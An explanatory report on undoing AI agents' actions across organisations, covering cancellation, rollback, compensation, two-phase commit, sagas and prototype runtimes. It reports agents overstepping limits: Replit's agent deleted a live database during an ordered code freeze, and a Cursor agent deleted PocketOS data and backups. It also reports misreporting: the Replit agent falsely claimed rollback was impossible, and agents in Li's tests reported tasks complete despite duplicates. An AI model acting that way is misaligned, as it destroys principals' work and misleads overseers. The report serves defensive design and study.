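# Reversing and cancelling the actions of AI agents across organisations

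## What does it mean to reverse an agent's action?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions for someone, with little or no approval of each step. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process documents, and are beginning to let them deal with other companies by asking for quotes, negotiating prices and placing orders. Some of these actions will be mistakes. A company can often fix a mistake in its own files by restoring an earlier copy. A mistake that another company has accepted is harder to fix, because that company has its own records and plans, and a say in what happens next. Databases, payment systems, purchasing departments, courts and stock exchanges had ways of undoing actions long before AI agents existed, but "undoing" does not mean the same thing in each of them.

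*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, gives an invented example. A company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace where each supplier has its own selling agent. The company authorises the procurement agent to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over a few days. Partway through, the person in charge notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access management system, the software that records what each user and program may do. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

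The buying company here is the agent's principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The supplier is the counterparty, the other side of the transaction. Closing the deal is the commitment, the point at which either the action binds the principal or the counterparty begins to rely on it. These two events often coincide, but a supplier might set stock aside while the agents are still settling the delivery date, or receive a binding order on Friday night and do nothing about it until Monday. Once the order is binding, the buyer needs a right to withdraw or the supplier's consent to get out of it. Once the supplier has relied on the order, by shipping goods, allocating stock or hiring subcontractors, the supplier also loses something if the buyer withdraws.

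The order would look normal to the supplier. Its agent negotiated for days with an agent that had a valid $20,000 limit when the talks began, and the correction happened inside a system the supplier cannot see.

The closest real case that Reid and colleagues cite is at Walmart, where agents from the company Pactum negotiate with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets. Humans still negotiate for the suppliers. Using agents on both sides would be a small further step, but as of mid-2026 the server order is still a hypothetical example.

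### Five ways to undo the server order

The example gives no final price, so suppose the agent closed the deal at $15,000. The manager finds out and wants to undo the purchase. Undoing it could mean five different things, and which of these are possible depends mostly on how far the order has progressed.

**Letting a hold lapse.** A hold is a temporary reservation of money, stock or a time slot that lapses unless someone confirms it. Suppose the marketplace had let the agent hold the servers at $15,000 for 24 hours and had asked for a separate confirmation. If the buyer's software had rechecked the spending limit at confirmation, the confirmation would have failed against the new $10,000 limit and the hold would have lapsed. The buyer would have no contract to get out of and would owe nothing unless the hold carried a fee.

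Even so, the supplier would have lost a day in which it could not sell those servers to anyone else. It would also have learnt that this buyer's agent was ready to pay $15,000, and it would still know this after the reservation expired. If the company comes back next week with $10,000 to spend, the supplier can use that knowledge to bargain.

A **cancellation window** is a stated period after commitment in which a party may withdraw on known terms. Reid and colleagues suggest something like this for the server order: a cooling-off period in the marketplace, along with a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before the final deal. A window helps the buyer because it can cancel without having to prove that the agent exceeded its authority or that the supplier should have known it had. If the terms allowed cancellation within 48 hours for a 3% fee, the buyer could end the order by paying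 $450.

Cancelling still leaves the fee, the delay in getting servers from somewhere else, and any work the supplier did in the meantime that the fee does not cover. A cancellation window also helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. The manager in the example has already corrected the limit and may well think the matter is settled, so the first sign of trouble could be an invoice that arrives weeks after a 48-hour window has closed. A 48-hour window is generous for one order that took days to negotiate, but much less so for an agent that places hundreds of orders an hour, because a person still has to find the bad one.

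**Restoring the exact earlier state** is what engineers call rollback, and it is probably what most people picture when they hear "undo". The buyer can roll back its own purchasing system by restoring last night's copy of the database, which removes the order from its records. But the supplier's records do not change and the servers still arrive. The buyer is arguably worse off than before, because it now has an invoice that matches nothing in its books.

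Rolling back the order itself would require the marketplace, the supplier, the bank and perhaps the delivery firm to return their systems to the same moment, losing every unrelated sale they had recorded since. They would not agree to this for one customer's $15,000. The rollback also would not bring back a van that is already on the road.

**Compensation**, as software engineers use the term, is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. For example, the buyer could send the servers back and the supplier could refund the $15,000. The two sides could instead agree on a smaller order, which may suit the buyer better, since it still needs servers and has $10,000 for them. The buyer could also keep the whole delivery and resell part of it, which does not require the supplier's consent but will probably bring in less than the buyer paid for it.

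After a return and a refund, both companies' books show two transactions instead of none. The buyer may have paid for return freight and a restocking charge, and it had neither the money nor usable servers during the exchange. Payment systems also have a point of finality, after which their rules don't let anyone revoke a payment. After that point, the buyer gets its money back only if the supplier sends a new payment, either willingly or because it is obliged to.

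**Obtaining a legal remedy.** If the supplier refuses, the buyer can ask someone with authority over both of them to decide. For the server order, Reid and colleagues see the marketplace's dispute process as the practical recourse. In other cases, the buyer might go to an arbitrator or a court. The decision-maker could release the buyer from the contract or order one side to pay the other. Lawyers also call a payment for loss "compensation", and the contract can remain in force after such a payment.

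The buyer's case may be weak. It did authorise $20,000, even if by mistake, and the supplier can argue that it dealt with an agent whose authority covered the price. There is also little settled practice for such disputes. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections "murky" when a purchase by an AI agent goes wrong. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), existing US law does not hold AI-run wallets responsible for the payments they make, so any claim has to be against a person or a company. Even if the buyer wins, it will have spent months on the case and paid legal fees, may have had to show the supplier its internal spending limits, and will probably have lost a supplier. Many companies would just keep the servers rather than go through this to recover the $5,000 above the intended limit.

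Money and goods are easier to reverse than disclosed information because they can at least be returned. Suppose the agent had also sent the supplier a list of the buyer's customers to explain how much capacity it needed. The supplier might agree to delete the file, but the buyer would have trouble checking that it had. Deletion also would not make the supplier's staff forget what they had read or undo what its software had already done with the names. Reid and colleagues say of data in general that the sender has no control over what the receiving organisation's agent does next. Of the five ways, only a hold placed before the agent sent the file would have worked completely.

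### When the mistake stays inside one organisation

When an agent destroys data, the loss may not be permanent, though reports tend to describe it that way, at least in the first few days. The best-known case of 2025 is an example. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. In July, during a "code freeze" in which Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, it deleted the application's live database. SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr mainly blames the use of a single database for both development and live use, which meant that the agent's commands during a building session ran directly on live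 data.

The agent then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that every version of the database was gone. Lemkin tried it anyway, and on 19 July he wrote, "The rollback did work" (quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025). Accounts of how it worked differ slightly. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, writes that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* a Replit spokesperson credits the service's checkpoints, which are saved versions of a project. Both can be true if Lemkin, not the agent, started the restore from a checkpoint, which seems the most likely reading. SaaStr calls the recovery successful, but how complete it was is harder to establish, because none of these accounts compares the number of records restored with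 the number deleted.

Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, explains the mechanism. Soto was writing for Neon, Replit's database supplier, two months before the deletion, so the match with what Lemkin did is an inference. Neon keeps a history of all changes to a database, typically for up to seven days. Each Replit checkpoint ties a saved version of the code to a moment in that history. When a user rolls back:

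- Replit asks Neon for a "branch", which is the database as it stood at the moment of the checkpoint. Neon can produce one almost at once, since the branch shares its unchanged data with the original and does not need a full copy.
- Replit loads the code from the same checkpoint, along with the agent's stored context from that time.
- The branch then takes the place of the current database.

This is rollback in the strict sense, and even when it works, it can discard changes the user wanted to keep. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation from the time, according to which a rollback discarded every change made after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Replit has since separated live databases from development ones. According to its current documentation, *Data recovery*, a user can return a live database to any second within a set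 period. That period is seven days by default, but it can be as short as six hours, or as long as 28 days on the more expensive plans. A user who discovers the damage after that needs a separate backup.

Lemkin got the data back because everything the agent had destroyed was in one system, which he had the right to restore. No outsider had to agree, and as far as the published accounts show, none had acted on the deletion. The modest stakes also helped. The Stack doubts that "production" was the right word for what it describes as a quickly built pet project. If the application had e-mailed all 1,206 executives to say that their accounts were closed, the rollback would have restored the accounts, but the e-mails would have stayed in the executives' inboxes.

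A case from April 2026 falls between Lemkin's database and the server order. An agent working in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live database of a company, PocketOS, along with its backups. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the data, first suggested that it could not recover anything, but later recovered the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company’s entire database* reports. Railway keeps another set of backups at a separate site in case of fire, flood or hardware failure, according to the company's explanation in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. PocketOS could not have restored the data by itself, but Railway was helping a customer, in public, and restoring the files left no one else worse off.

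If the buyer in the server order gets $15,000 back, the supplier loses a $15,000 sale, and it may already have turned away another customer for the same machines. Reid and colleagues call the buyer's problem "cross-boundary irreversibility", and people who sell undo tools describe a similar limit. The software company Rubrik offers a "rewind" function that returns files, databases and configurations to their state before an agent changed them. But its head of AI, Devvret Rishi, told IT Brew that bank transfers, and actions "outside of your four walls of control", are more difficult to undo. Rishi has a commercial reason to make the function sound broad, so his admission deserves some weight.

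## Why can an organisation not undo its agent's action alone?

After an agent commits an action or transfers data across an organisational boundary, the organisation it acts for "cannot unilaterally reverse it". Reid and colleagues call this cross-boundary irreversibility. The buyer can still get out of the server order if the supplier agrees, or if the marketplace's dispute process or a court releases it. But all three routes work "at human or legal speed", while the agents on each side can close a deal in seconds.

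A human purchasing manager who signs a bad order also needs the supplier's consent to cancel it, so the problem is much older than AI. With agents, more can happen before anyone notices. Reid and colleagues warn that when both sides automate their part, the chance to step in may pass before either principal can use it, unless someone has built a pause into the system.

### Three tiers of governance

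The amount of help the buyer can expect depends on the rules it shares with the other side. Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. If its invoicing agent passes a wrong figure to its reporting agent, the organisation can correct the figure in both without asking anyone else.

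In federated governance, several organisations run agents in a shared environment under common rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator such as a marketplace. The server order is an example. The rules can name an arbitrator or include a cancellation window. A window lets the buyer withdraw on its own, but only because the supplier accepted that possibility when it joined.

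In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority, and a company may not know who runs the agent on the other side. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that finds a product-comparison tool in a public directory. If the tool quietly collects the agent's data, no review board can remove it and no forum can hear a complaint. Contract and data protection law still apply in principle, but a company would struggle to enforce them against someone it cannot identify.

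A company can also end up in a different tier from the one it planned for. If it builds a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an agent instead, part of the system is outside the company's control, and the company may not have tested for that.

### How the supplier's reliance builds up

The invented timetable below shows how the supplier relies on the $15,000 server deal in the first day or so after the agent closes it at 9:00 on a Tuesday.

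| Time | What happens | What it takes to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 9:00 | The supplier's agent accepts the order. | The supplier agrees to cancel. It loses the sale and little else. |
| 9:05 | The supplier allocates the servers and turns away another customer who wanted them. | The supplier agrees and puts the servers back on sale. The other customer may have gone elsewhere. |
| 11:00 | The supplier engages a subcontractor to fit extra memory. | The supplier agrees, and the subcontractor either gives up the job or gets a fee for it. |
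| 15:00 | The subcontractor finishes. | Someone pays to remove the memory, or the supplier finds a customer who wants servers with that much. |
| 17:00 | A carrier collects the servers. | The carrier agrees to turn back, or the buyer receives the servers and returns them. |
| Wednesday 10:00 | The servers arrive and the buyer pays. | The supplier agrees to take them back and sends a refund. |

The buyer has a contract only with the supplier. It cannot call off the subcontractor and probably does not know there is one. If the manager notices the mistake at noon on Tuesday, the buyer has to ask the supplier, and the supplier has to ask the subcontractor. Either can refuse or charge for cancelling. The buyer cannot see which row of the table the order has reached, so it cannot tell whether the charge is fair.

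Slow paperwork gives buyers some protection from this. If the supplier's staff do not look at new orders until after lunch, the buyer can cancel by phone at noon at no cost to anyone. A supplier that uses agents to allocate stock and book subcontractors could get through the first three rows in under a minute, even at night. One of the controls that Reid and colleagues list, a "clearance period" before a transaction takes effect, would deliberately restore some of the delay.

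### Two-phase commit

Database engineers have worked since the 1970s on a related problem: how to make several computers complete a joint transaction together or not at all. Their classic answer is two-phase commit. Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, describe a version in which a single program, the coordinator, collects a vote from every participant. For the server order, the participants might be the buyer's purchasing system, the supplier's stock system, the bank and the delivery firm, with the marketplace as coordinator. It would work like this:

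1. Each participant does its part provisionally. The stock system earmarks the servers and the bank sets aside $15,000. Any participant can still pull out by itself.
2. **Prepare.** The coordinator asks each participant whether it is ready to commit.
3. **Vote.** A participant that cannot go ahead votes to abort. A participant that votes yes first saves its promise to disk, so that a crash cannot erase it. It is now "prepared" and can no longer pull out alone.
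4. **Commit or abort.** If every vote is yes, the coordinator tells everyone to make the changes final. If one participant votes no, or fails to answer in time, the coordinator tells everyone to abort.

The messages add little overhead. In Gray and Lamport's version, one participant starts by volunteering its vote, so *N* participants need 3*N* − 1 messages, or 11 for the four here. The promise in the third step is a greater burden. According to *The Computer System Trail* (2026), a participant that has voted yes must be able to commit in the next phase. The supplier can be sure of that only if nobody else can buy the same servers in the meantime. Databases usually ensure this with locks, which stop other transactions from changing a record. The standard rule, given in course slides from the University of Washington, is to hold every lock until after the commit.

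A lock is stricter than an ordinary hold because a prepared participant cannot let it lapse and has to wait for the coordinator. If the coordinator crashes after everyone has voted yes, the participants cannot tell whether it decided to commit or abort. The supplier cannot safely ship the servers, and it cannot safely sell them to someone else because the bank may already have paid for them. Gray and Lamport's fix, Paxos Commit, uses 2*F* + 1 coordinators and keeps working as long as *F* + 1 of them do. With three coordinators, for example, one can fail. But the supplier's stock is still locked while it waits for other companies' computers to decide.

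In June 2001, engineers on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list discussed whether companies would accept this. Bosworth (2001) thought it "highly unlikely" that a service could trust an outside client with anything that needed locks for a substantial time. Nick Nadgauda, chief technology officer of the software company Invertica, wrote that two-phase commit was "just impossible to implement" for long-running dealings between businesses. According to Bosworth, integration software typically avoided two-phase commit across whole applications even within a single company, partly because no one could predict how long the locks would last.

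Their objection is commercial as well as technical. The supplier loses sales while its stock is locked, and how long the lock lasts depends on how quickly strangers respond. Mark Potts replied in the same thread that two-phase commit is only a protocol for coordinating participants, and that companies could use it with looser isolation, meaning weaker locks or none. That is true, but a supplier that votes yes without reserving the servers may promise them to two customers.

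Two-phase commit would not have helped the buyer either. It prevents half-finished deals, such as a payment without servers, but the server order was a complete deal at the wrong price. The buyer's system would have voted yes like everyone else's, unless it had rechecked the spending limit first. Once the order was committed, the buyer could not have reversed it within the protocol, because Gray and Lamport require a committed participant to stay committed forever.

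### Two earlier standards for transactions between companies

In the early 2000s, BEA, IBM and Microsoft wrote specifications for transactions between web services, programs that other programs can call over a network. OASIS, a standards body, later adopted the specifications.

OASIS's *Web Services Atomic Transaction (WS-AtomicTransaction) Version 1.1* (2007) defines a standard message format for two-phase commit. It states that such transactions are usually short and need a high level of trust between participants, which rules out most dealings between companies that barely know each other. A transaction can carry an expiry time, after which a participant may abort, but only if it has not already decided to prepare, so a supplier that has voted yes cannot use the expiry time to back out.

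WS-BusinessActivity is meant for longer processes and does not use the locks. Each participant actually carries out its part, then tells the coordinator that it has finished. If something else then fails, the coordinator tells the finished participants to compensate, which means taking a further action to undo or offset what they did. Companies use a similar pattern, the saga, inside their own software.

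*Strengths and Weaknesses of WS-BusinessActivity for Cross-Organizational SOA Applications* (Wenzel, Freudenstein and Nussbaumer, 2009) tests the standard on a process shared by two universities, one in Germany and one in the United States. A student at one university drafts a thesis proposal, and an advisor at the other accepts it or asks for changes. If either cancels, the student's software has to restore the original draft and the advisor's software has to remove its stored versions. The researchers ran each university's service on its own server and had the services make the decisions at random.

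Cancellation worked across the two servers, but the test exposed two gaps in the standard:

- Only the coordinator can trigger compensation, and the standard does not settle what happens if it disappears. Wenzel and colleagues suggest giving each organisation a local helper program that would close the transaction after a timeout.
- The standard does not guarantee the order of compensation. Each of the student's edits built on the one before, so the software had to undo the newest first. The researchers got round this by keeping all the edits provisional until the end, which is closer to a hold than to compensation.

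The paper concludes that the standard suits organisations whose coordinator is in their own domain and not under a third party's control. Two companies that share a coordinator cannot both follow this advice.

It is hard to establish how much companies used these standards. The evidence is mostly engineers' opinions, with no counts of users, and some of it is older than the finished standards. In InfoQ's *Eric Newcomer on WS Transaction Standards*, Newcomer, who co-chaired the OASIS committee, said that almost no one had implemented an earlier standard called BTP. Newcomer reported demand for WS-AtomicTransaction, but the examples were customers connecting their mainframes to other systems and links between Microsoft and Java software. Newcomer called these environments "controlled", and they were not deals between strangers. The interviewer doubted that WS-BusinessActivity would catch on,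 since nothing apart from local transactions and two-phase commit had spread widely in 25 years. Newcomer expected compensation to gain ground as companies came to rely on more outside services.

A post on a Microsoft blog from around March 2004 expresses doubt that the atomic half of the specifications is generally applicable. Pat Helland, a long-time advocate of distributed transactions, went further in *Life beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007), writing that developers of large applications generally do not rely on them. But he was writing about large systems in general, so this is only indirect evidence about dealings between companies.

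The most likely explanation for WS-AtomicTransaction is that it required companies to trust each other more than they did. WS-BusinessActivity required less trust but also specified less. According to Wenzel and colleagues, compensation could mean a full rollback, a "plan B" or any other action. A buyer could send a standard message asking the supplier to compensate and still not know what the supplier would do, by when or for what fee.

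### Why disclosed data is different

With enough money and goodwill, the buyer and supplier can reverse the server order at any row of the table. Sharing the customer list that the agent might have sent with it may be impossible to undo fully. By the time the supplier deletes the file, its sales team may have called some of the customers, or its software may have used the names to train a model. Data may also come with permissions from other people or obligations to them, such as the customers' consent or a promise of confidentiality. Reid and colleagues call it a "data obligation failure" when data reaches another organisation without them. The buyer may then have broken a promise to its customers even if the supplier does nothing wrong.

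The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some help with personal data. Under Article 17, people can require a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use their data, to erase it without undue delay. They need one of the listed grounds, such as withdrawn consent, unlawful use, or the controller no longer needing the data. Exceptions apply, for example when the controller needs the data for a legal claim. Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person asks, the controller must also tell them who those recipients are.

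Suppose one of the customers asks the buyer to erase their details. The buyer does so and notifies the supplier. Article 19 does not itself require the supplier to delete its copy. If the supplier is also a controller, it has to work out whether Article 17 applies to its own use of the data. Article 17 often will apply, since a server supplier has little reason to keep a list of someone else's customers.

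But the right to erasure belongs to the people whose data is in the file, so the buyer cannot use it to get back a price list or a product design. For those, the buyer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

Microsoft Outlook can recall a message only if the sender and recipient are in the same organisation, so it could not pull the customer list back from the supplier. Gmail's "Undo Send" works for outside recipients, but only because Gmail waits for up to 30 seconds before it sends the message. An agent that sends files directly to another company's system has no such delay unless someone builds one.

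## What can the organisation running the agent do with its own software?

The organisation can build such a delay itself, because the AI model inside its agent only requests the use of tools, such as "book flight" or "send e-mail", and a separate program, the runtime, carries out the requests. Whoever controls the runtime can record each request, hold it back, refuse it, or make a later request that offsets it.

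### Sagas

In 1987 the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to run long transactions without long locks. As Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, describe it, a saga splits a long transaction into small ones that each finish on their own, and pairs each with a compensating step that can undo its effects. Their example is an agent that books a trip. With invented prices, it might go like this:

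1. The agent books a flight for $600. The compensating step is to cancel it for a full refund.
2. It books a hotel for $400. The compensating step is to cancel the room, for which the hotel charges $80.
3. It tries to rent a car, but the rental company has none left.

The runtime now works backwards, cancelling the hotel and then the flight, and the traveller ends up with no trip and $80 less. As in the test by Wenzel and colleagues, the newest step must be undone first when it builds on an earlier one. If the hotel had given a discount to passengers on that flight, cancelling the flight first could have voided the discount while the room was still booked.

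A saga doesn't lock the airline's or the hotel's records, so it avoids the main commercial objection to two-phase commit. But outsiders can see the half-finished state. For example, the hotel might turn away another guest because the agent has booked a room that it cancels ten minutes later.

A compensating step is also an ordinary request to another company, so it can fail. Suppose the hotel's system does not answer the cancellation. The traveller now owes either $80 or $400, depending on whether the cancellation went through. If the runtime cancels the flight anyway, the traveller may be left with a room and no way to get there. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, do not let their software compensate a step while a later step that depends on it still stands or may still take effect. That rule would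 keep the flight booked until someone has established whether the hotel booking was cancelled. But they note that waiting on one uncertain step can use up the time another step needs, and here the airline's free cancellation period might run out during the wait.

### Running the compensations automatically

A programmer can write out the compensations for a fixed sequence of bookings in advance, but an agent chooses its next step as it goes, so the programmer would have to anticipate every path it might take. Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) instead has the runtime log every tool call with its inputs and results. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it works backwards through the log and compensates each action the agent has taken.

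To undo a flight booking, RAC needs the information that "cancel flight" undoes "book flight" and that the cancellation requires the confirmation number from the booking. The agent's developer can supply these pairs of actions. The tool's developer can also supply them, through an extra label that Perera and colleagues propose for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents find and call tools. If nobody has supplied a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one.

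Perera and colleagues ran RAC on two sets of simulated tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and repeating each task three times. RAC succeeded 97% of the time on airline customer service, compared with 82% for the same kind of agent without RAC. On retail, the figures were 100% and 90%. Success includes handing the customer to a human without leaving anything half done. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand, did about as well on these tasks but was slower. This comparison is slightly unreliable because Perera and colleagues could not get SagaLLM's published code to work and had to repair it.

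In the test closest to the trip example, the agent has to book flights for three people. The third booking is rigged to fail, so the agent then has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and the ordinary agent in none. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, all three failed in every run. Three runs are too few to say much about which system is better, but the failures show that logging the calls does not guarantee a clean reversal.

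If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this as a simplification, because raising an error for every harmless call that has no compensation, such as printing text, would interrupt normal work. But sending an e-mail has no compensation either. If the agent in the server order had e-mailed the customer list to the supplier, RAC could cancel the order and treat the disclosure as needing no reversal.

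### Holding actions back until the end

Cordon and Atomix, two research prototypes from 2026, deal with this by delaying actions they could not take back.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's whole task as one transaction. Changes to local files go into a temporary copy, and outgoing messages and requests wait in an "effect outbox". When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together, including which information each pending message came from, then releases or discards the messages. In the paper's example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they may leak the key.

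The check uses the rules in force when the task commits, not when it began. Under the paper's rule, a transaction can commit only if it is valid under the user's current intent, the agent's current authority and the organisation's policy. The buyer in the server order lacked this check. A runtime could have applied it to the agent's final acceptance, but could not have held back the earlier offers until then, because the agent needed the supplier's reply to each offer before making the next.

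Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Stand-ins for the existing defences stopped 14 in time and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon looks for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle other mistakes, such as a purchase at the wrong price, which was not among the five risk types.

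In the reported tests, Cordon cut the average task time by about a quarter, excluding time spent waiting for approval. With waiting included, tasks took 31.4 seconds when the approver accepted everything, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. They were faster, at 23.6 seconds, only when the approver rejected risky actions, because rejection ended the task early. On two sets of ordinary tasks, Cordon made no meaningful difference to the agent's success.

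*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts actions by how far it can reverse them. The paper uses the example of a trip with a refundable flight, a hotel that charges for cancellation, and a confirmation e-mail that nobody can unsend. Atomix makes the bookings immediately and cancels them if the task fails. It holds the e-mail and tells the agent only that it is queued. Atomix sends the e-mail once all the steps are complete and no earlier work on the same bookings can still interfere.

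To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 tasks that were bound to fail for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a broken tool, and counted the e-mails that went out anyway:

- With no protection, all 500 did.
- With a saga, 400 did, because a compensation runs only after the e-mail has left.
- With a system that returns to a saved checkpoint and replays the work, 200 did.
- With Atomix, none did. But when the researchers deliberately gave the e-mail tool the wrong label, 300 got out.

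Two older techniques also scored zero once the researchers had adapted them to e-mail, so the result is due more to the delay than to Atomix itself. Atomix does take less work per tool, needing 17 lines of code rather than 30 or 50.

Atomix stood out less at recovering from faults. On 30 simulated retail tasks, with a 30% chance of a fault at each call, it finished 17 cleanly and the checkpoint system finished 16. Most of the other methods finished no more than two.

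Delay stops working when a task contains two irreversible actions. Atomix has to release one first, and if the second then fails permanently, the first has already happened. Mohammadi and colleagues state that no runtime can avoid this alone, because the receiving services would have to take part in a joint commit, and ordinary web services and mail servers don't.

### Reversibility Classes

How well Atomix works depends on how well the tools are labelled. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes a common set of labels called Reversibility Classes. The last column below applies its definitions to the server order.

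| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule for the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as the action changes nothing outside | Act freely | Looking up the supplier's prices |
| R1, restorable | The principal can put the exact earlier state back | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or spend from an approved budget | An order the buyer can cancel for a 3% fee |
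| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | An order the supplier must agree to cancel |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate it | Never act alone | Sending the customer list |

The same purchase can be R2 or R3 depending on the supplier's terms, so no single label on the buyer's "place order" tool can be right for every supplier.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the principal must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The server order meets the first condition in the buyer's own database but fails the other two.

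Their experiments showed the same drawback as Replit's rollbacks. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit erased that person's work every time. A method that merged the changes kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when the edits were on the same line.

Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, programs that offer tools through the protocol. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The labels are draft judgements made with help from AI.

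They then compared their labels with the hints that MCP tools already carry. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, a developer can mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat) or "open world", meaning that it deals with outside systems. If the developer leaves the hints blank, the defaults describe the worst case: not read-only, destructive, not safe to repeat and open world. The protocol does not guarantee that any of these hints are accurate.

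Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0 and other open-world tools R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. They could classify 481 tools this way. The result differed from their own label for 118 of them, with 85 classed higher and 33 lower. No combination of hints produces R2, so the conversion misclassified all 13 comparable tools that they had labelled R2. This means MCP tools have no standard hint to show that a buyer can cancel an order for a fee.

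Some of the 118 differences may come from errors in the draft labels, so 118 is not a count of wrong hints. A reviewer looked at 150 of the tools, rated 148 and agreed with the draft label on only 75. The reviewer rated 67 tools higher than the draft and six lower. The sample included all 31 tools with the draft label R1, but the reviewer gave that label to only two tools. Part of this gap arises because the definition leaves unclear whether an automatic notification to an outsider counts as an effect.

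The 75 of 148 is not an accuracy rate. The reviewer was Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, who approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The sample also took roughly equal numbers from most classes, so it contained only 34 of the 333 R0 tools, which are probably the easiest to label. Nobody has yet had several independent people rate the same tools, so it is unknown whether two companies would give a tool the same class.

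Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where a rule based on the classes would have paused for approval. It would have paused before the harmful action in all 29 attacks they could trace to a specific action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that pauses before every change. All 11 of the additional attacks were caught only because the rule treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. No agent ran under either rule, so the replay does not show that the classes prevent harm in practice.

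### When a request gets no answer

Unlike in the earlier cases, the runtime sometimes can't determine whether an agent's action took effect. Suppose the buyer's agent sends the $15,000 order and the connection times out. *RetryBench* (2026) lists three possibilities: the request failed before it took effect, it is still running, or it has finished but the result is not visible yet. If the agent sends the order again, it may buy the servers twice. If it gives up, the buyer may have no servers, or an order it doesn't know about.

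Retrying an action without checking whether it has already taken effect can duplicate it. In one simulated task from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), in which an agent activates a customer's account, retrying without checking caused duplicates in 20% of runs with mild faults and 72% with severe faults.

Good models already check whether a request took effect before retrying it, but they can still duplicate a request that is delayed. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes with services such as billing, e-mail and support tickets, and injected faults. When a request had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the request in 0.5% of episodes. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56%, because they checked, found nothing, and sent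 it again just before the original arrived. In 90% of all episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

Li proves that no amount of checking can guarantee that an agent finishes the job without creating a duplicate unless there is a known limit on the delay before a request takes effect. An agent that always finishes the job within time *T* of a timeout when the first request was lost must resend within *T*. But the first request may instead take effect after a delay *δ*, and new records may take a further time *λ* to show up. If *δ* is longer than *T* + *λ*, the agent sees the same things in both cases until it resends. It therefore resends in both, and in the second case it creates a duplicate.

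If the supplier promised that every request would take effect within two minutes, the agent could wait that long and then check whether its request had done so, but few services promise this. When Li let delays range from 40 seconds to two hours, agents that waited up to an hour still acted either not at all or more than once in 16% of episodes.

An idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with its request so that repeating the request does not repeat its effect, works better. Suppose the buyer's agent labels the order "A17". If the supplier has already processed A17, it returns the original result. Otherwise, it processes the order and records the key. The supplier therefore processes the order only once, even if the first copy of the request arrives an hour late.

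Li tested this by changing the services but not the agents. In the original version, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. In the changed version, every service accepted them for any action that could do harm if repeated. The table shows the share of episodes with a duplicate, for four models combined.

| What went wrong | Few services accept keys | All services accept keys |
|---|---|---|
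| The request took effect but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service reported an error but had acted | 21% | 6% |
| The request took effect 90 seconds late | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% | 7% |

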